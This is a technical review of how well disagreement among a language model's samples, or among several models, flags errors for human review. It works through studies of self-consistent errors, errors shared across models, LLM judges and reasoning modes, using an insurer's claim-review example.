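Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. They collected about 350 answers from each model to each question and measured the errors in powers of ten. For the median model, differences in average error between questions made up 90.6% of the variance in error, and scatter among answers to the same question made up the rest. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error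 by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers had scattered around the truth.

In another test, copies of a model revised their answers after reading each other's. This removed 93% of the spread within a group but left the shared error almost unchanged. If an insurer had its ten runs exchange answers before counting votes, most of the flags for human review would disappear even though most of the errors would remain.

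These questions were hard for the small models, whose answers came within a factor of about 3.2 of the correct value only 12–34% of the time. The experiment also tested averaging the answers rather than using their spread to flag questions for review. Shared errors might still be larger on questions where the spread is wider, in which case spread would help rank those questions.

Free-text answers have the same problem. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that semantic entropy compares an answer with the other answers the model might give, not with the facts.

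### Causes of repeated error

A model may repeat an error because its training data contained it. Farquhar and colleagues give common misconceptions as an example. They also distinguish two other causes from arbitrary guessing: training that rewarded a false answer, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. Misconceptions are the easiest of these to test. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports a mean semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Wrong answers varied slightly more, but both averages are close to zero.

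On the estimation questions, all 15 models gave answers that were too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This systematic tendency accounted for a median of only 17% of the shared error, so most of that error was specific to individual questions.

The prompt can also cause errors that every sample repeats. If the insurer pastes last year's policy into it, all ten samples will apply an exclusion that no longer exists. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition, states more generally that a model given the same prompt repeats systematic mistakes whatever the random seed.

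If the answer key is wrong on a question, a model that answers correctly every time will appear to repeat the same error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible key errors. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main source of error. They could matter more for a strong model on an easy benchmark, where the model makes few real errors.

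### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely word at every step, and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer self-consistent if all 15 samples matched its meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They compared meanings in the same way as semantic entropy does. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers right or wrong, and a manual review of 300 of its marks found one mistake.

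The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. The nine models were Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. They therefore made fewer errors overall, but a smaller share of those errors showed up as disagreement between samples.

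A larger model may repeat about as many errors as a smaller one, but on different questions. It may correct some of the errors that the smaller model made in every sample, and repeat a single wrong answer on questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in the training data and biases introduced by supervised training cause these repeated errors, but they say that the causes need further study. Reasoning may also contribute. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a model's wrong answers coincide more often when its reasoning mode is on.

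The number of errors that every sample repeats also depends on the temperature, since samples agree more often at lower settings. At a higher temperature, some of the errors that Tan and colleagues called self-consistent would have varied between samples, though right answers would have varied more too.

To test detection, they built two sets of answers for each model. One contained right answers and self-consistent errors, and the other contained right answers and the same number of inconsistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROCs were as follows:

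| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors follows largely from how those errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples agreed, then scored them by how much the samples disagreed. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, as does a share *q* of the right answers. Each error then ties with that share and ranks as less doubtful than the rest, so the AUROC is *q*/2. It cannot exceed 0.5, and it equals 0.46 if 92% of the right answers are unanimous. Across four models and both datasets, the measured values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.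 Fresh samples or the use of word probabilities could explain the values slightly above 0.5.

The frequency of these errors is more informative, because the definition does not determine it. The table also includes a method that asks the model about its own answer. The definition does not involve this method, yet its score fell from 0.76 to 0.63, so self-consistent errors seem harder to detect by other means as well, though not impossible. On TriviaQA the same method scored 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B, so a model sometimes rates as doubtful an answer that it gives every time.

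### The limit on detection

With *S* self-consistent errors, which disagreement never flags, and *V* others, the largest share of errors that the check can catch is

$$D_{\max}=\frac{V}{S+V}.$$

Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims and makes 100 errors, 40 of which it repeats in every sample. Comparing samples can flag at most the other 60, or 60% of the errors. If the insurer switches to a larger model that also repeats 40 errors in every sample but makes only 20 others, the limit drops to 20 of 60, or 33%. The table below assumes that the check flags every error it can and no correct answers.

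| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 claims | 100 | 60 |
| Self-consistent errors | 40 | 40 |
| Other errors | 60 | 20 |
| Largest share of errors that disagreement can flag | 60% | 33% |
| Error rate without the check | 10% | 6% |
| Selective risk with the check | 40/940 = 4.3% | 40/980 = 4.1% |

The larger model is much better on its own. Once the insurer adds the check, the two models perform almost equally, because the errors the larger model avoids are mostly ones that reviewers would have seen anyway. With the larger model, reviewers receive 20 claims instead of 60. A real check does worse than one that flags every disagreement, because a rule that accepts an answer when eight of ten samples agree also accepts wrong answers that one or two samples contradict.

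The changing mix of errors also lowers the AUROC, even if each kind is as easy to detect as before. AUROC averages over pairs of wrong and right answers, so the overall value is the average for the two kinds of error, weighted by their shares. With Tan and colleagues' values of 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for the rest, the AUROC for the smaller model is 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.71. For the larger model it is 0.60, because two thirds of its errors are self-consistent. An AUROC measured on one model may therefore overstate how well disagreement detects errors in its successor.

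The insurer cannot find *S* from its flags. It has to check some unanimous cases against the truth, as the auditor did with case 4.

### Whether a second model catches them

A different model might not repeat the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This suggests that most self-consistent errors are specific to one model. But Llama was five times larger and probably made fewer errors of any kind. The 9.6% also leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer as Qwen in most samples but not all, so a single answer from Llama would match Qwen's error somewhat more often than that.

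Tan and colleagues used the difference between models to build a better detector, which they call a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples turns its internal states into an error score. The detector combines this with a score from the first model's internal states,

$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{second}},$$

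with the weight λ chosen on validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the classifiers were trained on the other dataset, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

The gain depended on the second model. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the original classifier scored 0.825. Adding a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.845. The larger Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.869 and 0.879. The best weight for Qwen2.5 72B was λ = 1, which ignores the first model, so part of the benefit seems to come from the second model being stronger and not just different. The method also needs labelled examples and access to internal states, which users of commercial models don't have.

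Comparing text requires neither. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how similar a model's samples are to each other and to samples from other models. The difference between these averages is

$$EU=\overline{s}_{\text{own}}-\overline{s}_{\text{other}}.$$

If samples from the insurer's model are identical, with a similarity of 1, but their average similarity to other models' samples is only 0.4, the result is 0.6, whereas resampling alone would have shown no uncertainty.

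Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers where a model's own samples varied least, wrong answers showed significantly more disagreement with the other models than right ones did. Disagreement between models was less useful when the model's own samples varied more, and most useful in tasks with a unique correct answer. Adding the two kinds of disagreement ranked errors better than using disagreement among one model's samples alone. Both methods used ten samples, either two from each of five models or ten from one, so an organisation can gain something by spreading its samples over several models.

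A method that needs less computation takes one answer and measures how improbable it is under a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, averaged the second model's log-probabilities over the words of the answer and converted the result to perplexity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Results on TriviaQA were mixed. For answers from Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, while Llama's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.89. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method was compared with measures that use a single run. Gorbett and Jana note that semantic entropy, which needs several runs, scores higher than their method.

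### Errors that different models share

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
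| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 12.7% |

The 60% is not directly comparable with the 9.6% in Tan and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their figure excludes the first model's errors on questions that the second answered correctly. If the second model correctly answers half of the questions that the first gets wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as the first on 30% of them, not 60%. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, whereas free-text trivia questions allow many.

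On an approve-or-deny decision two wrong models always match, so what the insurer needs to know is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

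Here *c*ₒᵦₛ is the observed rate of agreement and *c*ₑₓₚ is the rate expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, but it also works with plain answers. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate on binary decisions agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If they agree 94% of the time, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

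The table applies this to 1,000 claims. Each model makes 100 errors, and the insurer escalates every claim on which they differ.

| Errors that both models make | κ | Claims escalated | First model's errors caught | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent models) | 0 | 180 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 39 | 0.32 | 122 | 61 | 4.4% |
| 70 | 0.67 | 60 | 30 | 7.4% |
| 100 (identical models) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

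The row with 39 shared errors uses a correlation estimated from real models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no decision: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a plausible misconception. They assumed that each model approves a case when its underlying score for that case passes a cut-off, and they used the votes to estimate the correlation between models' scores. The correlation was about 0.6 for open models from different families. Two 90% accurate models with that correlation share 39 of the 100 errors that each makes in 1,000 cases.

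Li and Hai found that errors in repeated samples from one model at a temperature of 0.7 had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples barely reduced the cost of errors. This is strong evidence against using disagreement between samples to detect errors in binary decisions, because a second sample usually repeated the first one's mistakes. A second model is clearly better than a second sample, but it still misses a large share of errors. The estimates exclude pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because their correlation cannot be determined.

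More accurate models tend to be more alike in their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for developer, architecture and size. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The overlap in mistakes grew with accuracy on both of their benchmarks, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues caution that their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and does not establish a cause. Both studies predate the current strongest models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared confident errors in GPT and Claude models in a small exploratory analysis.

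Choosing a second model from another company may reduce shared errors less than expected. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that models' wrong answers agreed 2 percentage points more often when the models shared a developer, but over 5 points more often when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs, and Li and Hai found no clear family effect after adjusting for ability. The insurer would do better to count shared errors on its own audited claims.

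Asking the second model to grade the first model's answer doesn't avoid the problem. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct, which is why judges in Kim and colleagues' tests overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In Goel and colleagues' tests, all nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B's actual accuracy was 41% and Llama's was 51%.

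### Panels of several models

Adding more models brings diminishing returns when their errors overlap. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so their nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The shared difficulty of the pairs explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent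 voters. Part of the overlap came from a common bias towards "contradiction", which made up half of the wrong labels on pairs that all nine models got wrong.

Voting gains little under these conditions. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Li and Hai show that the error of a majority vote approaches a floor as the panel grows,

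$$\varepsilon_\infty=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where *p* is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the correlation between their scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the floor is 14%, compared with 20% for one model. No number of extra votes reduces it further.

A majority vote succeeds only if enough models are right, but one dissenting answer is enough to send a case to a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), wrong models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the majority of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, compared with 9.5% for the best single model. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so escalating every split would have caught at least about 90% of the majority's errors. Similarly, in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37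 models were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but they all gave the same wrong answer on only one of those.

If every pair on which the models disagree goes to a reviewer, few answers can be accepted without review. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 29 of those unanimous answers (9%) were wrong. Reviewers would have had to read the other 681 pairs, which included 251 of the panel's 280 errors and 430 pairs that the majority had already answered correctly. Kohli calculates that if nine models with the same accuracy had voted independently, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

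Some of these errors are debatable. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators had disagreed. A split in the panel on such a pair may indicate a contested case rather than a mistake.

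## Agreement in stronger models and reasoning models

Samples from a stronger model usually agree more often. Disagreement becomes a better signal for review if the extra agreement is on right answers, but if it is on wrong answers, a larger share of the mistakes never reaches a reviewer. Tan and colleagues found signs of the second outcome. In their results, larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that were the same in every sample.

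### High agreement in GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit from July 2026, uses the coursework of 53 graduate students in computer science. The students, whom the paper calls runners, wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The runners collected 265,000 samples on 394 questions, and on average two or three runners covered the same question under the same conditions.

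Across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark, the rank correlation between the agreement rate and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always rise together. The correlations were mostly higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA Diamond (0.20 to 0.38). When a model guesses, its wrong answers are more likely to match by chance on GPQA Diamond, which has three wrong options per question, than on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers.

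The table shows GPQA Diamond results for a system that accepts an answer when at least 80% of the samples agree. The last column follows from the other three and is approximate.

| Model | Error rate without the check | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 42% | 59% | 28% | 61% |
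| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 29% |

GPT-4.1's samples reached 80% agreement on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A reviewer given the other 23% of entries would see 29% of the errors, hardly more than the 23% expected if the same number of entries were picked at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, the reviewer would be given 38% of the entries and see more than half of the errors.

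GPT-4.1 was bigger and more expensive than mini but slightly less accurate on these questions. Agreement therefore rose without a gain in accuracy, and the comparison does not show what happens when both rise. The audit mentions post-training, the stage that adapts a model after it has learned from text, as a possible reason the answers became more uniform, but did not test this.

Many of these errors persisted with high agreement across different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every runner who sampled GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement, although the runners wrote their prompts separately. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, since the audit found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

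Nobody recorded the model versions or the dates of the runs, so differences between versions could have affected the results. A later run with recorded versions, a single prompt and 20 samples on 48 GPQA questions gave similar results. GPT-4.1 and mini were both right 48% of the time, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%. The run was too small to establish that agreement tracked correctness less well in GPT-4.1 than in mini.

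The audit also includes a small check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of the same 48 questions and no control over temperature. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers and was more accurate overall (63% compared with 58%). Models from different companies also made some of the same errors. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice as often as their biases towards certain answer letters would predict. GPT-4.1 and Opus did so on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

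### The order of the options

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. The audit tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions the margins of error overlap. Mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time regardless of its text, although each letter was correct equally often.

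Drawing more samples cannot reveal this preference, because every sample from one prompt has the options in the same order. The insurer's prompt has a similar weakness if it always offers "approve" before "deny". The insurer could reverse the two words in half of the runs without adding any runs. If the answer for a claim changes with the order, a reviewer should see that claim, even if all the runs within each half agree.

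### Newer models and easier questions

The GPT-4.1 figures do not carry over to current systems. According to Vellum's compilation of the launch results, OpenAI reports 96% accuracy on GPQA Diamond for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. At that accuracy, a selective risk of 48% is impossible at any useful coverage. If 4% of all answers are wrong and the system accepts 77% of all answers, at most 4/77, or about 5%, of the accepted answers can be wrong, even if the check catches no errors.

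Checking agreement could still miss most of the remaining errors, but there are now too few of them on GPQA Diamond to test this. An error rate of 4% on its 198 questions is about eight errors, and some of those questions may have wrong answer keys.

A test on other questions gives better evidence about newer models, though not the latest ones. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and calculation problems based on financial tables. They compared each model's answer to a question with its answers to three variants of that question. Variants reworded or translated the question, reordered the options, or added irrelevant text. Their consistency score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the answers match.

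| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Lower consistency | 1,577 | 801 |

Without a check, 8.7% of the answers were wrong. Accepting only the consistent answers, which made up 90% of the total, lowers the error rate to 5.8%. A reviewer would read the other 2,378 cases and find an error in one out of three, so this tenth of the cases contains 40% of the errors. The check worked much better here than it did for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, where the flagged cases contained barely more than their proportional share of the errors.

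The other 60% of the errors pass the check, and a stricter threshold hardly helps. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1, the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05%. Combining the two models would not catch all of these errors either, because the models shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many as expected if they failed independently. The counts include the same question under up to ten kinds of change, so the number of separate mistakes is far smaller. Each score is also based on very few answers, so more samples might have revealed more disagreement.

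The kind of task mattered more than the difference between the two models. On the first-level exam questions, 48% of the errors were consistent, compared with 83% on the calculation problems, even though free numerical answers leave far more room for wrong answers to differ. A model that takes a figure from the wrong row of a table will probably do so again when the question is reworded. An insurer's model also works from documents, so its errors may be more like those on the calculation problems than those on the exam questions.

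### Questions the model mostly gets wrong

Agreement is least useful when the questions are too hard for the model. Suppose that unanimous samples are three times as likely when the most common answer is right as when it is wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, unanimity raises the odds of being right from 9:1 to 27:1, so 96% of unanimous answers are right. If a model is right 37% of the time, unanimity raises the odds from 0.59:1 to 1.76:1, so only 64% are right. An agreement threshold that works for routine claims may therefore miss too many errors in unusual ones.

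*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, sampling 64 answers per question from each model. Taking the most common answer instead of a single sample lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

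Both results follow from how voting works. Let *p* again be the chance that one sample is right. With many samples, a vote is almost always right if the right answer is the most common one, and almost never right otherwise. Voting therefore raises the chance of a right answer by about 1 − *p* on some questions and lowers it by about *p* on others. If 30% of samples are right and 45% agree on one wrong option, voting reduces the chance of a right answer from 30% to nearly zero. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so losses on 56.6% of them are unsurprising. The high rate of losses reflects the difficulty of the questions more than a separate defect in voting.

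The agreement rates matter more for escalation:

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5 7B: questions | Most common answer right | Llama 3 8B: questions | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to below 50% | 56 | 34% | 79 | 30% |
| 50% to below 75% | 83 | 28% | 84 | 33% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 53% | 35 | 29% |

Qwen's answers were more accurate when agreement was high, but a system that accepted only the top group would decide 30% of the questions and get nearly half of those wrong. Llama's agreement did not predict its accuracy, which in every group was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed and calls this the largest open question in the paper.

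Agreement can still be used to reduce the number of samples. In a simulation with the GPT-4.1 data, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with no increase in errors. Bahuguna tried a similar rule, which accepted the answer if at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed and otherwise continued to 64. It used about 40 samples per question for Qwen and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Such rules only have to predict which answer would win a longer vote, and the first few samples are good evidence of that whether or not the winning answer is correct.

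Sending uncertain questions to a more expensive model worked less well. In the GPT-4.1 data, a system that passed low-agreement questions up to the next model answered at most 36% of questions correctly, while mini alone answered 40% correctly. GPT-4.1 was no better than mini on these questions, so escalation increased spending and reduced accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning and the variety of samples

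Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, asked whether this training also reduces the variety of what the model writes. They first trained two models on solutions written by a stronger model (distillation), then compared each before and after reinforcement learning.

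They stopped solutions to competition problems at 200 intermediate points and drew 128 continuations from each model at each point. Another language model grouped the continuations by meaning, so that a change of notation did not count as a new idea. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 8B produced on average 2.3 fewer distinct continuations per point, and Gemma 3 12B produced 8.0 fewer. The entropy across the groups also fell, by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.43 for Gemma.

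If most samples follow the same line of reasoning, their agreement is weaker evidence, closer to one opinion repeated than to several opinions that match. But Saha and colleagues took all their starting points from solutions that ended in the right answer, and they grouped the next steps of the reasoning, not the final answers. Their result makes it plausible that wrong answers also become more alike, but they did not measure this.

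Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. In a second experiment, versions of Qwen3 8B were tested on 500 mazes. The distilled model solved 7.6% and the one trained with reinforcement learning solved 13.0%. When the software blocked every move into a wall, the distilled model did better, solving 62.6% compared with 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid many illegal moves, but had also made it less likely to try other legal routes. It also helped models recover from errors. When the researchers inserted a misleading step into a mathematical solution, models trained with reinforcement learning still reached the right answer more often than distilled ones, by 4 to 29 percentage points across four models.

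### Reasoning switched on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually doesn't show whether reasoning, training data or size causes a difference. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model that lets users switch reasoning on or off. Its weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in both modes. Althoubi tested the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, drawing eight samples at a temperature of 0.6 for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. With four other models included for comparison, the total was 74,944 samples.

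The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random without replacement, are identical. If a problem has *n* wrong answers and *nₐ* of them give answer *a*, the index is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose four of ten samples are right and six are wrong. If the wrong samples split into three pairs, each with a different answer, the index is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 6/30, or 0.20, and the right answer wins the vote. If four of them give one answer and two give another, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 14/30, or 0.47, and the right answer ties for first. If all six agree, the index is 1 and the right answer loses.

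Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

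If wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options, the index would be 0.33 on GPQA Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, so wrong answers were already far from random with reasoning off. A fixed preference for certain letters cannot by itself explain the increase, because both modes use the same weights and the same order of options. But reasoning might change the strength of that preference.

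A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the problems it still gets wrong may be ones with a tempting wrong answer. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that produced at least two errors in each mode. The index was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median difference of 0.12. Some comparisons used as few as 12 problems, and only four of the nine differences were statistically clear on their own, so the main evidence is that all nine were in the same direction.

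One plausible explanation is that reasoning corrects careless slips, which vary from sample to sample, but leaves misunderstandings, which recur across samples. That would match Tan and colleagues' finding for larger models. Althoubi also argues that agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment because errors were concentrated. That can hardly be the whole reason, because neither model in that experiment was a reasoning model.

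Reasoning also has an opposing effect, which is to reduce the number of problems on which the spread of the wrong answers can decide a vote. These are the problems on which fewer than half of the samples are right, since the right answer wins whenever most samples are right, however the wrong answers are distributed. On average, such problems made up 36.9% of the total with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on. On AIME the share fell from about 80% to 17% for the smaller model, while on GPQA Diamond it fell only from 47% to 34%.

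Althoubi found that voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 in models both with and without reasoning. Going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in the models without reasoning and by 1.1 points in those with it, which had less to gain because they were already right about 96% of the time.

### Detecting errors when the model reasons

To test how well agreement reveals errors, Althoubi calculated its AUROC in each mode:

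| Model and problems | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Agreement ranked errors well in both modes, but slightly less well with reasoning on. The difference on the other four benchmarks may be partly an effect of pooling them. With reasoning off, the smaller model was right 19% of the time on AIME and 76% on MMLU-Pro, so a score could rank errors well just by separating the two benchmarks. With reasoning on, accuracy was more even. When each benchmark was taken separately, agreement worked better with reasoning off on only three of the five. On GPQA Diamond the AUROC was almost the same in both modes (0.742 and 0.735 for the smaller model), but on MMLU-Pro it was clearly lower with reasoning on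 (0.723 compared with 0.852). In the comparison across all eight models, agreement worked very slightly better for those that reasoned.

Lucky guesses also limit the AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is then *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. No score based on the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

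$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}, \qquad K=\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

With reasoning off, Qwen3 8B was right on 50.8% of the GPQA answers that named a valid option. With *c* = 0.25, this gives *K* = 0.34 and an AUROC ceiling of 0.84. With reasoning on, accuracy was 62.9% and the ceiling was 0.90. Reasoning therefore raised the limit on how well agreement could separate right answers from wrong ones, but the measured AUROC rose by less than 0.01.

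A lower AUROC with reasoning on is no reason to switch reasoning off, because AUROC doesn't measure how many errors the model makes. On MMLU-Pro, the larger model made 125 errors per 1,000 questions with reasoning on and 187 with it off. With reasoning off, reviewers would have to find and correct 62 errors per 1,000 questions to match the model's unreviewed accuracy with reasoning on. But reasoning used about 4.5 times as many tokens, so eight samples with it on use about as many tokens as 36 with it off.

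Reasoning also rules out measuring doubt from the answer probabilities of a single run, which would take less compute than comparing several runs. After a long chain of reasoning, those probabilities show only how the model would finish that particular chain. Bahuguna examined samples from Qwen2.5 7B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, and picked those that disagreed with the most common answer. In these samples, the chosen letter's median lead over the next option was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. The doubt was visible only in the differences between chains.

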